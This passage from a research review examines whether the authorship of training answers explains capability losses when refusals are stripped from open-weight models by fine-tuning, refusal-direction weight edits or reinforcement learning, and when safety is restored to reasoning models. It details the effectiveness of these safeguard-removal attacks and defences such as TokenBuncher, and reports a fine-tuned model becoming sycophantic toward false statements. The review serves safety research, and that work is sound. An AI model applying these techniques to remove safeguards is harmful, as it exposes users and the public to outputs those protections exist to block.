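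They also gave seven legal tasks to the version trained on 100 harmful examples. It improved on the three that required a free-form answer, including a rise from 12.5% to 21.4% on one about a buyer's liability for a company's debts. It got worse on all four that required a single choice, including a fall from 70.9% to 59.8% on one about causation. This is the opposite of what we would expect if borrowed answers mainly damaged extended writing, as the arithmetic scores suggested. Seven legal tasks are too few to settle this, but the results suggest that the form of the expected answer matters as well as its difficulty. Training on free-form replies may make a model worse at replying with one word.

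Kumar (2024), in *Overriding Safety Protections of Open-Source Models*, came closer to a controlled comparison. Each request in the training data came with both a harmful answer and a refusal. Kumar trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the harmful answers and another on the refusals, using the same requests and settings. The two copies and the original then answered 1,000 trivia questions. Kumar also repeated the questions with a false statement about the topic in front of each one, and again with an irrelevant statement. The percentages of correct answers were:

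| Model | Question alone | After a false statement | After an irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.1 | 49.2 | 48.0 |
| Trained on harmful answers | 52.1 | 29.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained on refusals | 55.5 | 44.4 | 45.2 |

The three-point drop on plain questions is close to what chance could produce with 1,000 questions, where each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, but the 20-point gap after a false statement is far too large to be chance. Kumar concludes that training on harmful data made the model more uncertain and less truthful. When that model answered plain questions correctly, its answers had an average perplexity of 1.42, compared with 1.22 for the original and 1.23 for the copy trained on refusals. Perplexity here measures how sure a model was of its own answers, not how familiar the training data had been.

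Uncertainty doesn't explain the large gap well. An irrelevant statement affected the copy trained on harmful answers no more than it affected the original. When a false statement led this copy to a wrong answer, its perplexity was 1.43, lower than the original's 1.56, so it was more confident in its mistakes. It seems to have learned to go along with whatever the user said, which would extend the compliance it was trained for. The model may still have contained the correct knowledge.

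Kumar doesn't say where the answers came from. The dataset's name, LLM-LAT, suggests a link to *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), which describes a similar dataset. That dataset's harmful answers came from Zephyr-7B-Beta, a fine-tuned version of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, and its refusals came from Llama-2-7B-Chat. If Kumar used this dataset, both copies learned from another model's text, but only one got much worse.

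That would count against the simplest form of the provenance hypothesis, in which any borrowed text does damage, but not against the version based on familiarity. The refusals came from an older model in the target's own family, and the target already refused, so it probably assigned them a much higher probability than it assigned Zephyr's harmful answers. But the result also fits the opposite view, that learning to comply does the damage no matter who writes the answers, because Kumar's design changed the author and the behaviour together.

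### Large losses after training on books

Halloran removed refusals from six models in two ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 examples. Of these, 98% came from a dataset of book text, so people had written nearly all of it. The other 2% were harmful examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset by Ji and others, and Halloran doesn't identify who wrote the answers in them. The second method used no completions. It estimated which direction in the model's internal states is associated with refusing, then edited the weights so that the model could no longer write along that direction.

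Three of the six models were ordinary assistants and three were reasoning models, which write a reasoning trace before they answer. Halloran measured general helpfulness with seven tests of knowledge, common sense and instruction following, and averaged the percentage falls:

| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after fine-tuning | Refusals after weight edit | Helpfulness lost to fine-tuning | Helpfulness lost to weight edit |
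|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 99.4% | 24.6% | 38.7% | 11.8% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 98.4% | 24.9% | 9.9% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.5% | 50.8% | 22.4% | 16.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 81.2% | 34.8% | 70.6% | 2.8% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 45.4% | 21.7% | 26.2% | 14.3% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 39.3% | 28.8% | 26.5% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

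Across all six models, fine-tuning lowered scores by 13.4% on average and the weight edit lowered them by 2.2%. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the weight edit removed more refusals than fine-tuning did and left helpfulness unchanged. Refusal in this model therefore seems separable from the abilities these tests measure, and the 20% loss from fine-tuning must come from something other than the removal of refusals.

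Much of the loss was in instruction following, which IFEval tests with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a required format. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's IFEval score fell from 79.9 to 30.9, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's fell from 73.5 to 31.9. Without IFEval, the average loss is about 8.7% for fine-tuning and 2.6% for the weight edit, which reduces the difference between the methods from sixfold to roughly threefold. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the two losses are then almost equal, at about 8% and 7% respectively.

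Fine-tuning also made the models less faithful to what they had read. Halloran had them summarise discussions from city council meetings and measured the share of summaries that contradicted the discussion or added to it. This share was 54.7% for the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 96.7% for the fine-tuned version and 43.3% for the weight-edited version. Across all six models, fine-tuning raised the share by an average of 41.2 percentage points, while the weight edit lowered it by 1.7.

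An assistant seldom writes like a novelist, so most of this training text was presumably off-distribution for the models, and to that extent the losses fit the provenance hypothesis. But the models were also learning a different task. A passage from a book doesn't answer a request, keep to a word limit or stick to the facts of a meeting, and a model that has learned to continue stories would do badly on the tests where these models did worst. Halloran didn't train a model on the book text without the harmful examples, or on the harmful examples without the book text. Either run would have helped to show which part of the data caused the losses.

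Qwen3-4B-Thinking is the exception. It lost 2.8% from fine-tuning and 5.4% from the weight edit, although Halloran writes that fine-tuning did more damage in every model. One reason is that its IFEval score started at only 38.0 and had less room to fall; fine-tuning lowered it to 37.4. But even on the other six tests it lost only about 3%, while the other models lost between 7% and 13%, and the study doesn't explain this difference.

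It is also hard to tell why the weight edit lowered this model's test scores. The edit probably damaged something other than refusal, since scores dropped even though refusals fell only from 81.2% to 70.6%. The drop might instead mean that refusal and reasoning share mechanisms in a reasoning model, so that removing one harms the other. Scores fell by 1.1% and 5.5% in the other two reasoning models, compared with at most 0.6% in the three ordinary assistants, but three models of each kind are too few to say whether reasoning models are more vulnerable in general.

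Halloran's results also make the reassuring scores of 2023 less convincing. Qwen3-4B-Instruct lost about 7% on MMLU, from 70.6 to 65.8, and 37% on instruction following. Testing on MMLU alone would have shown only modest damage. Lermen and colleagues used only multiple-choice tests, so a similar loss in their models could have gone undetected.

### What changed along with the source

The weight edit is a poor control for the source of answers, because it does away with the training as well as the borrowed text. The difference between 13.4% and 2.2% is the cost of one particular course of fine-tuning, and the authorship of the text is only one of its ingredients. Comparing the studies with each other doesn't solve the problem, since almost everything about them differs:

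| Study | Who wrote the answers | Examples | General ability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | text-davinci-001, with light editing by hand | 100 | Six-test average moved by −1.0 to +2.6 points |
| Zhan and colleagues | Llama 2 70B without safeguards | 340 | GPT-4 down 0.7 to 3 points on four tests |
| Lermen and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Llama 2 70B up a point on two tests |
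| Qi and colleagues, harmful examples | Anthropic's models | 100 | MT-Bench down from 8.00 to 7.46 |
| Kumar | Probably Zephyr-7B-Beta | Drawn from 4,950 | Trivia score down 3 points, or 20 after a false statement |
| Halloran | Book authors for 98%, not stated for the rest | 5,000 | Down 13.4% on average |

The largest loss followed training on the only dataset written mostly by people, but that dataset was also one of the largest and the least like an assistant's usual work. The number of answers matters even when their source stays the same. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B-Chat on 50, 100, 500 and 2,000 answers from text-davinci-001. After training on 100, the model gave forbidden answers to 99.5% of the test questions, so more training answers could raise that rate very little. Its helpfulness declined as the dataset grew.

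In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) show how much the strength of training can matter. They attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways and tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack. When they chose settings solely to make Qwen3-8B as harmful as possible, full fine-tuning cut its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 59% to 18%. When they accepted only settings that lowered a model's score by at most a tenth of its original value, every model still had at least one attack that made it highly compliant.

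The same attack can ruin a model or leave it nearly intact, depending on how heavily the model is trained. Each before-and-after study reports one or a few points from this range. With the same answers from the same author, a researcher who stops training as soon as the refusals are gone will report a much smaller loss than one who continues. Hossain and colleagues' limit of a tenth also allows real damage, since a model may lose up to that much on MMLU-Pro and more on a test they didn't use to choose the settings.

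Halloran's follow-up experiment supports the same conclusion. To restore refusals in the models with edited weights, Halloran trained them on OpenHermes, a dataset of 243,000 synthetic instruction examples. Counting repeated passes, this was about ten times as many examples as in the first experiment, and the target models hadn't written these either. But the training steps were a fiftieth of the size, and the examples were ordinary assistant tasks. Halloran reports no drastic loss of helpfulness. Training on a large amount of borrowed text therefore doesn't necessarily do serious damage if the steps are small and the tasks are familiar. Halloran changed both the step size and the kind of text, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

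None of these studies matched answers from different sources for length, format and correctness, or trained on each set until refusals had fallen by the same amount. Most were designed to show that refusals are easy to remove, which didn't require these controls. The TokenBuncher experiments come closer because they pair the same harmful questions with a dataset's answers and with the model's own.

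## Dataset answers against the model's own answers in safety removal

Feng and colleagues used harmful questions from the BeaverTails dataset to remove the refusals of three models in two ways. In one set of runs, they trained the models on the dataset's answers with supervised fine-tuning. In the other, they trained the models on the models' own answers with reinforcement learning. The models that learned from their own answers kept nearly all of their reasoning ability, while several of those that learned from the dataset's answers lost around half of their score on grade-school arithmetic. But some of the other differences between the two sets of runs could also explain the gap.

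### The scores

Feng and colleagues used two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Ministral-8B from the French company Mistral. The two methods took a similar amount of time on the same hardware. Because the damage from supervised fine-tuning depends on the size of the training steps, they ran it with a standard step size and with the smallest and largest sizes in wide use. Ministral collapsed at the largest step size, so they lowered the maximum for that model.

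In the table, "harmful answers" is the percentage of 313 harmful requests for which a classifier judged the model's answer harmful. The other columns show the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, MATH (competition problems) and MMLU-Pro.

| Model | Training | Harmful answers | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 9.3 | 81.0 | 65.4 | 44.9 |
| | Dataset answers, small steps | 32.9 | 74.8 | 64.2 | 40.0 |
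| | Dataset answers, standard steps | 65.2 | 36.4 | 45.8 | 38.0 |
| | Dataset answers, large steps | 64.5 | 40.0 | 41.2 | 37.4 |
| | Own answers | 72.5 | 78.8 | 63.6 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 5.8 | 89.4 | 70.4 | 57.2 |
| | Dataset answers, small steps | 30.0 | 87.6 | 70.8 | 57.1 |
| | Dataset answers, standard steps | 65.5 | 33.2 | 61.0 | 49.6 |
| | Dataset answers, large steps | 68.1 | 49.4 | 52.6 | 45.8 |
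| | Own answers | 78.6 | 89.2 | 72.4 | 57.1 |
| Ministral-8B | None | 20.1 | 73.0 | 52.0 | 42.6 |
| | Dataset answers, small steps | 69.0 | 74.2 | 49.2 | 38.6 |
| | Dataset answers, standard steps | 64.9 | 70.4 | 41.4 | 35.8 |
| | Dataset answers, large steps | 70.9 | 43.2 | 25.6 | 38.0 |
| | Own answers | 83.7 | 75.0 | 52.6 | 41.4 |

After training on their own answers, all three models stayed within 2.2 points of their original scores on every test. GSM8K and MATH each had 500 problems, so chance alone could produce differences of that size. These models also gave more harmful answers than any model trained on the dataset.

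Feng and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the existing ones unchanged. The model scored 87.8 on GSM8K after training on its own answers, compared with 49.6 or 35.0, depending on the step size, after training on the dataset's answers.

The drop in GSM8K scores probably overstates the loss of ability. With standard steps, Qwen2.5-7B dropped 56 points on GSM8K, which tests grade-school arithmetic, but only 9 on MATH, which tests competition problems. It still solved 61% of the MATH problems, so it could still do basic arithmetic. With large steps, it did better on GSM8K than with standard ones, but worse on MATH. A change in how the model answers would explain these results better than lost ability. The answers in BeaverTails are short, so the model may have learned to answer easy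 questions in a sentence or two and to write out its working only when a problem looks hard. Zhang and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model showed a similar drop on GSM8K after training on final answers without working.

Another result suggests a change of format. Feng and colleagues rewrote a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge so that each question states a harmful purpose. The original Qwen2.5-7B scored only 15%, presumably because it refused most of the questions. It scored 65% after training on its own answers and 52% after training on the dataset's answers with standard steps. Training on the dataset's answers with large steps gave 12%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. This version had lost most of its refusals, so it probably often failed to pick an option.

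### Who wrote the dataset's answers

To make BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues had Alpaca-7B answer the opening questions of conversations in which people had tried to provoke other models. They collected three answers to most questions, increasing the randomness of the sampling to make the answers more varied. The answers average 61 words.

These answers are probably unfamiliar to the target models. Alpaca-7B is an older model from a different family, and the added randomness makes some of the wording unlikely even for Alpaca-7B. But Feng and colleagues didn't measure the perplexity of the answers under the target models, so it's unknown how unfamiliar they are.

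The answers are also of modest quality. After Ji and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B further, GPT-4 judged the new version more helpful than the original in 86% of comparisons. The labels also contain errors. In the release that Feng and colleagues used, only one crowdworker labelled each answer. In the larger release, several did, and they agreed 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe. Some of the "unsafe" training answers may therefore have been harmless, which could help explain why training on the dataset removed fewer refusals.

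Feng and colleagues also had a language model rate the usefulness of the harmful answers from 0 to 10. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 9.1 after training on its own answers and 7.7 after training on the dataset's answers with standard steps. Answer length may explain part of this gap, because the rating model was instructed to give short answers a low score.

The comparison is therefore between a weaker model's short answers and the target model's own. It doesn't include answers written by people or good answers from a strong outside model.

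It is also unclear how many answers the supervised runs used. Feng and colleagues write in their main text that both methods used the same 4,000 questions, but they report 15,000 question-and-answer pairs in an appendix. The number of training steps they report fits 4,000. If the true figure is 15,000, the supervised runs had far more outside text to learn from than the main text suggests.

### How much the step size explains

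The reinforcement-learning runs used the smallest step size from the supervised runs, and took fewer steps. A comparison at equal step size therefore has to use the table's small-step rows, where the contrast is much weaker. After small-step training on the dataset's answers, Qwen2.5-7B kept a GSM8K score of 87.6, and its other two scores hardly changed. But this training also removed far fewer of its refusals, as the model answered only 30% of the harmful requests harmfully, compared with 79% after training on its own answers.

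Training Ministral-8B on the dataset's answers in small steps raised its rate of harmful answers to 69%, about as high as larger steps did. Its GSM8K score rose slightly, while MATH fell by 2.8 points and MMLU-Pro by 4.0. Training on the model's own answers did better on all four measures, but the differences in the three ability scores were small. A weaker model's answers can therefore remove most of a model's refusals without greatly reducing its reasoning ability.

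Feng and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning faces a strict trade-off between removing refusals and preserving ability, but their evidence is weak because it covers only three step sizes. Most of the change in Qwen2.5-7B's refusals and arithmetic happened between the small step and the standard one, which is ten times as large. An intermediate size might have removed most refusals with a modest loss of ability.

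Hossain and colleagues searched far more settings. Even when they limited the loss on MMLU-Pro to 10%, supervised fine-tuning of all the weights brought their 21 models to an average harmfulness of 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that the trade-off is weaker than Feng and colleagues claim, but a model can lose much more on other benchmarks than on MMLU-Pro. When trained with large steps, Ministral-8B lost 11% of its MMLU-Pro score and 41% of its GSM8K score. A model just within Hossain and colleagues' limit could have lost nearly as much of its arithmetic ability.

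### What else reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning also differs in that it can make answers less likely. Suppose the model writes four answers to a question, and they score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The method subtracts the average, 0.25, from each score, which leaves 0.75 for the first answer and −0.25 for each of the others (Feng and colleagues' version then rescales these numbers). The update makes the first answer more likely and the other three less likely. Supervised fine-tuning on the dataset only makes the given answers more likely, so it never directly trains the model to avoid its own refusals.

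The two methods also differ in how much they can teach. A score is a single number for a whole answer, and it mostly teaches the model whether to comply. A dataset answer specifies every word, so the model also learns the author's tone, mistakes and typical answer length. This difference comes from having an outside author, but two other differences between the methods don't. Reinforcement learning draws new samples as the model changes, so the training text stays close to what the model would already write. Feng and colleagues also penalised the model for drifting from its original probabilities. This penalty had a small weight and may have mattered little, but they report no attack without it.

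Their study did not include supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of the model's own compliant answers, which would separate the effect of the answers' source from that of the training method. Suppose such a run removed as many refusals as the dataset's answers did with standard steps. If Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score stayed near 89, the dataset's answers would have caused the drop to 33.2. If the score fell about as far, the protection would have to come from reinforcement learning itself. The first result still would not show whether unfamiliarity, brevity or poor quality did the damage, unless the two sets of answers matched in length and correctness.

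Evidence from other kinds of training is mixed. On-policy learning usually causes less forgetting in harmless tasks too, but Kim and colleagues' reasoning model lost most of its competition score after training on its own guided solutions.

Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) report in *GRP-Obliteration* that removing refusals with reinforcement learning largely preserved the usefulness of fifteen models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) write in *Bait* that four concurrent papers all found reinforcement learning more destructive to safety than supervised fine-tuning, but those four include the Microsoft paper and Feng and colleagues' paper, so this isn't separate evidence.

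### A defence against learning from one's own answers

Reinforcement learning depends on variety among the model's answers. If all four answers in the example were the same refusal, they would all get the same score, so none would differ from the average and the model would learn nothing from them. With TokenBuncher, a defence by Feng and colleagues, the developer tries to create this situation by training the model before release to give nearly the same answer every time to a harmful request.

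Such training lowers the entropy of the model's answers. Feng and colleagues prove that

‖∇J(θ)‖ ≤ C · √H

Here J is what the attacker is trying to increase, the left side is the size of the training signal, H is the average entropy of the model's answers, and C is a constant. Reducing the entropy to a hundredth lowers the limit to a tenth. The proof assumes that the scores have a maximum and that the model is still close to its starting point. It gives no value for C, so a developer can't use it to calculate how low the entropy has to be.

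This limit doesn't apply to supervised fine-tuning on outside answers, where a compliant answer produces a larger update when the model is almost certain to refuse.

Feng and colleagues first tried reducing entropy directly on a set of harmful questions. After an attack, Qwen2.5-7B still gave harmful answers 42% of the time, because the low entropy didn't carry over to all of the attacker's questions. They then used reinforcement learning for the defence as well, rewarding the model for low entropy on harmful questions and penalising it for changing its behaviour on harmless ones.

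Low entropy alone makes the tokens that begin a compliant answer very unlikely, but it keeps their order relative to other unlikely tokens, so they can quickly become likely again once an attack weakens the refusal. TokenBuncher therefore also spreads a little probability at random over tokens the model wouldn't normally choose. An attack that draws probability away from the refusal then amplifies this noise, and the model starts to write nonsense.

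After a reinforcement learning attack, a defended Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 0.3% of requests and scored 68.8 on GSM8K. Without the noise, the figures were 2.2% and 89.0. The defended model lost about 20 points although it had learned only from its own samples, so training on a model's own answers doesn't always protect its reasoning, at least when a developer has prepared the model to fail.

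### Why earlier defences fell short

Most earlier defences aim to protect a model against supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers. Booster, for example, simulates a training step on such answers and limits how much the model can learn from it. CTRAP simulates a similar step and trains the model to break down after it. Feng and colleagues tested four of these defences on Qwen2.5-7B. After a reinforcement-learning attack, between 57% and 75% of the defended models' answers were harmful, compared with 79% for the undefended model. The researchers argue that reinforcement learning doesn't train the model towards fixed answers, so it changes the model in ways that the simulations don't cover.

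This is plausible, but some of the same defences fail even against the kind of attack they were designed for. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six defences, including Booster and CTRAP, against prolonged supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers from BeaverTails. All 72 defended runs ended with a more harmful model than the one released. They attribute this to each defence assuming a limited attacker, since an attacker who keeps training eventually exceeds the limit. TokenBuncher wasn't among the six, but Feng and colleagues tested it against longer reinforcement-learning attacks. These raised the rate of harmful answers to no more than 2%, though role-play questions unlike those in the defence's training raised it to 14%. Adding some role-play questions to that training brought the rate back to zero.

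TokenBuncher reportedly lowers scores on harmless tasks by 0.3% in relative terms. Averaged over the three models and three tests, the drop is about 0.2 points, with individual changes ranging from a loss of 2.6 to a gain of 2.4. The 0.3% figure doesn't include refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The models' compliance with those requests fell by 2.4 to 3.2 points, for example from 98.4% to 96.0% in Qwen2.5-7B.

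The four earlier defences reduced the model's ability far more, lowering Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score from 89.4 to between 36.4 and 77.0 before any attack. However, Feng and colleagues ran them at their default settings, and Hossain and colleagues found that tuning a defence's settings reduced the loss of ability in five of six cases.

An attacker can also combine the methods, using supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers and then reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues report that a model defended by TokenBuncher then becomes harmful again only by losing much of its mathematical ability, and that adding SEAM, an earlier defence, increases the loss. They compare it with an undefended model that went through reinforcement learning alone. But their first experiment showed that supervised training on harmful answers can lower an undefended model's scores too. So some of the loss may come from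 those answers rather than the defence, and an attacker whose answers fit the model better might avoid that part.

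## Swapping the source of answers when safety is added to reasoning models

Researchers have compared sources of training answers more closely when adding refusals than when removing them. Most of this work is on reasoning models. Training a model to reason at length often weakens its refusals, and the safety training that restores them can make the model worse at mathematics and science, a loss known as the safety tax. Several groups have measured this loss after training the same model on safety answers from different sources.

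*SAVeR²* (2026) measures the tax as the whole drop in reasoning score after safety training, which combines the loss from learning to refuse with the loss from the text used to teach refusal. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) links the tax to the older "alignment tax", the loss in tasks such as translation and reading comprehension after RLHF, and describes the loss as inevitable. If the tax depends on who wrote the answers, part of it is avoidable, and the same may be true of the losses after safety removal.

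### Safety answers from outside

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named the effect in *Safety Tax*. They trained three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on 1,000 examples from each of two datasets. They built one, DirectRefusal, by putting the same reasoning trace, "I should not answer this question!", before existing refusals of harmful questions. The other, SafeChain, has long traces that consider each request separately.

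One of the models, s1.1-32B, averaged 63.4 on three tests of mathematics and science before safety training. It averaged 56.3 after SafeChain and 32.5 after DirectRefusal, which is below the 40.8 that the underlying Qwen model scored before reasoning training. But DirectRefusal reduced harmful answers much more, from 60.4% to 0.8%, compared with 30.8% after SafeChain.

SafeChain's answers came from a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its large reasoning model, R1. One of the three target models was a smaller model that DeepSeek had made the same way. Training on SafeChain lowered this model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, by one point, compared with seven for s1.1-32B and eight for LIMO-32B. Huang and colleagues conjecture that safety data lowers scores less when it resembles what the target would write. The test has only 198 questions,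 so a one-point drop is about two questions and an eight-point drop is about sixteen.

LIMO-32B's rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5% after SafeChain. If its eight-point loss on GPQA is real, something other than learning to refuse must have caused it, since the model didn't become any safer.

To build the *SafeChain* dataset, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a 70-billion-parameter model answer each of 50,000 requests five times, and kept a request only if a safety classifier accepted all five answers. This left 40,000 requests, each with one answer. In an early source swap, they then trained two smaller R1 models on these requests with either SafeChain's answers or GPT-3.5's. On LiveCodeBench, a test of programming problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.3 before training, 39.6 after training on SafeChain's answers and 14.5 after training on GPT-3.5's. The 8-billion-parameter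 model showed the same pattern.

However, GPT-3.5's answers had no reasoning traces, so the models were also learning to answer without thinking first. On HumanEval, which has easier programming problems, the 7-billion-parameter model improved by more than 20 points with either set of answers. It could evidently still program, and probably got worse at long reasoning instead. GPT-3.5's answers also made the models much safer than SafeChain did, so the two versions differ in how much their behaviour changed.

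Training on outside answers doesn't have to weaken reasoning much. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 a written safety policy along with each harmful request, had GPT-4o grade the resulting traces and answers, and kept 1,000 of about 41,000. They used these to train five R1 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The average reasoning score fell by only 1.1 points, and the largest model's score rose from 74.8 to 76.1, which is evidence against an inevitable loss of reasoning ability. The answers came from outside the five target models, but all five had learned to reason from R1's output, so its style was probably familiar to them. The strict grading and the small number of examples may also have helped.

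### Answers from the target model itself

Lee and colleagues' lemma on KL divergence implies that training a model on its own acceptable answers requires the smallest change to the model. They tested the idea with a method called ThinkSafe, in which the target model answers SafeChain's harmful and harmless requests, with an added instruction to refuse the harmful ones. A classifier discards unsafe answers, and the model trains on the rest, including their reasoning traces.

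Lee and colleagues compared this with training on outside data, using LoRA in every case. The table shows the average score on four tests: GSM8K, MATH500 (500 competition problems), the 2024 AIME and GPQA. Each model attempted every question eight times.

| Target model | Before | DirectRefusal | SafeChain | STAR-1 | Own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.95 | 40.62 | 39.86 | 41.69 | 43.97 |
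| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.87 | 63.98 | 60.93 | 65.02 | 64.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.47 | 74.29 | 73.93 | 74.62 | 77.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.08 | 77.98 | 78.68 | 78.59 | 78.42 |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.56 | 81.77 | 79.06 | – | 82.12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.69 | 82.37 | 79.82 | – | 82.85 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 53.77 | 52.87 | 53.54 | 52.20 | 57.30 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 69.18 | 67.64 | 69.30 | 68.19 | 69.61 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 67.68 | 62.94 | 64.07 | 64.51 | 67.57 |

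No model lost more than a point after training on its own answers, and the nine models gained 0.8 points on average. Training on SafeChain lowered the average by 1.9 points, and the smallest model lost the most, 5.1 points. The comparison between self-generated answers and SafeChain is the fairest in the table, because the requests came from the same collection and the models went through the data the same number of times. DirectRefusal and STAR-1 had only 1,000 examples each, and the models went through them more often.

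Training on SafeChain made Qwen3-14B both worse at reasoning and less safe. On StrongREJECT, a test with 313 harmful requests, the model gave harmful answers to 3.2% before training, 46.7% after SafeChain and none after training on its own answers. As with LIMO-32B, the loss of reasoning doesn't correspond to how much the model learned to refuse.

Qwen3-8B is the main counterexample. Its average rose from 76.08 to 78.68 after training on SafeChain, slightly more than after training on its own answers. But every dataset in the table raised this model's average, even DirectRefusal with its one-sentence traces. Its GPQA score before training was 50.7, lower than the 4-billion-parameter model's 52.3, so it may have been losing points because of the form of its answers rather than poor reasoning. If so, almost any further training could have corrected that.

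The average also doesn't show a loss on the AIME, the hardest test. SafeChain lowered the AIME scores of all six Qwen3 models by between 4 and 10 points. Qwen3-8B, for example, fell from 74.2 to 70.0, while its score in grade-school arithmetic rose from 85.3 to 93.0. When the six models were trained on their own answers instead, their AIME scores changed by between −1.7 and +5.8 points. The AIME has only 30 problems, so none of these changes means much alone, but all six scores would fall by chance less than 2% of the time. The R1 models, whose training text had more in common with SafeChain, showed no such pattern. One gained three points, one hardly changed and one lost six.

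### Perplexity and a swap between families

Lee and colleagues also measured how familiar each dataset was to the target model before training. For Qwen3-1.7B, the model's own answers had a perplexity of 1.55, compared with 7.35 for STAR-1. Part of this gap arises because they sampled the model's answers with settings that favour its more likely tokens. The safety policy may also contribute. R1 was given the policy when it wrote STAR-1's traces, which quote from it, but the target model has to predict those quotations without it.

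Training on this far less familiar text did not measurably harm Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning. Its average score was 64.87 before training, 65.02 after training on STAR-1 and 64.39 after training on its own answers. High perplexity alone therefore doesn't predict a loss. When training is light, a thousand examples may be too few for unfamiliar wording to do much damage.

Swapping data between two models of similar size had a much larger effect. Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-1.5B each generated a dataset with the ThinkSafe method, then trained on the other's dataset. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points. A swap between Qwen3-8B and the 7-billion-parameter R1 model also lowered both models' reasoning scores. The requests, instruction and filter were the same for both models, so these swaps come closer than the other experiments to changing only the source of the answers.

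The two models differ in ability, though. R1-Distill-1.5B averages 53.8 on the four tests and Qwen3-1.7B averages 64.9. The filter checked answers for safety, not correctness, so Qwen3-1.7B may have learned the other model's mistakes. But a drop of 22.6 points would leave it at about 42, well below R1-Distill-1.5B, so copied mistakes probably aren't the whole explanation. The two model families also mark the start of a reasoning trace differently. If some of those markers ended up in the training data, they could have disrupted Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning regardless of how the answers were worded.

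Lee and colleagues had larger models of the same family write the training data, but their size didn't make up for the difference in source. R1-Distill-1.5B still gained more reasoning for each point of safety from its own answers, and Qwen3-0.6B got no consistent advantage from the larger models' answers.

### Rewording the outside answers

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, by Xie, Huang and colleagues, has the target model reword existing safety answers and reasoning traces from an outside source instead of writing new ones. The model keeps the decision to refuse. If its version is too long or mentions the rewording task, the original stays in the dataset. Because the message should stay the same, this method can isolate the effect of wording, which comparing answers by two different authors can't do.

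Xie and colleagues tested the method, which they call DGR, on s1.1-7B with DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and a third dataset, R1-ACT, whose traces follow a fixed series of steps. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8 on four reasoning tests and gave safe answers to 38.3% of harmful requests. The results after training were:

| Dataset | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, reworded | Safe answers, original wording | Safe answers, reworded |
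|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4% | 98.1% |

Rewording DirectRefusal in the model's own words recovered 30.2 of the 39.3 points lost with the original, but slightly reduced safety. Rewording STAR-1 recovered only 3.4 points. After training on the reworded answers, the model still lost between 9 and 16 points, far more than any model lost after training on its own answers in the ThinkSafe experiments.

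Two further series of runs varied how much original text the model saw. In the first, the model's reasoning accuracy was 56.6% with 100 examples from DirectRefusal in their original wording, and 16.4% with 600. In the second, the total stayed at 600 examples, and raising the reworded share from none to all raised accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%. A dose-response pattern like this is better evidence than a single comparison. But both series include a run on 600 original examples, and the two results, 16.4% and 29.0%, are 12.6 points apart. Differences of that size may therefore mean little, although the 37.4-point gain from rewording is about three times as large.

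Most of the original examples also seem to have added very little safety. Ten examples from DirectRefusal raised the share of safe answers from 38.3% to 89.3%, and the full thousand raised it to 99.5%. Much of the tax in these experiments may therefore come from continuing to train after the model has learned to refuse.

Xie and colleagues argue that the loss follows from a shift in the model's distribution. To measure the shift, they compared the trained model's answers to mathematics problems with the original model's, and found that the answers differed more when accuracy was lower. This is almost bound to happen, because a model that starts refusing mathematics problems will give answers that are wrong and unlike the original's. The perplexity of the training text under the original model would have been a better measure, because it doesn't depend on what happens during training.

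### What else rewording changes

The original DirectRefusal repeats one sentence a thousand times as the model's entire reasoning. This can teach a model to stop reasoning after a single line on any subject. Rewording replaces the sentence with many variants, so it removes the repetition as well as the unfamiliarity. In the example Xie and colleagues print, the new trace is still one sentence long, but the answer now includes a list of legal alternatives, so the reworded data also shows the model more ordinary, helpful writing.

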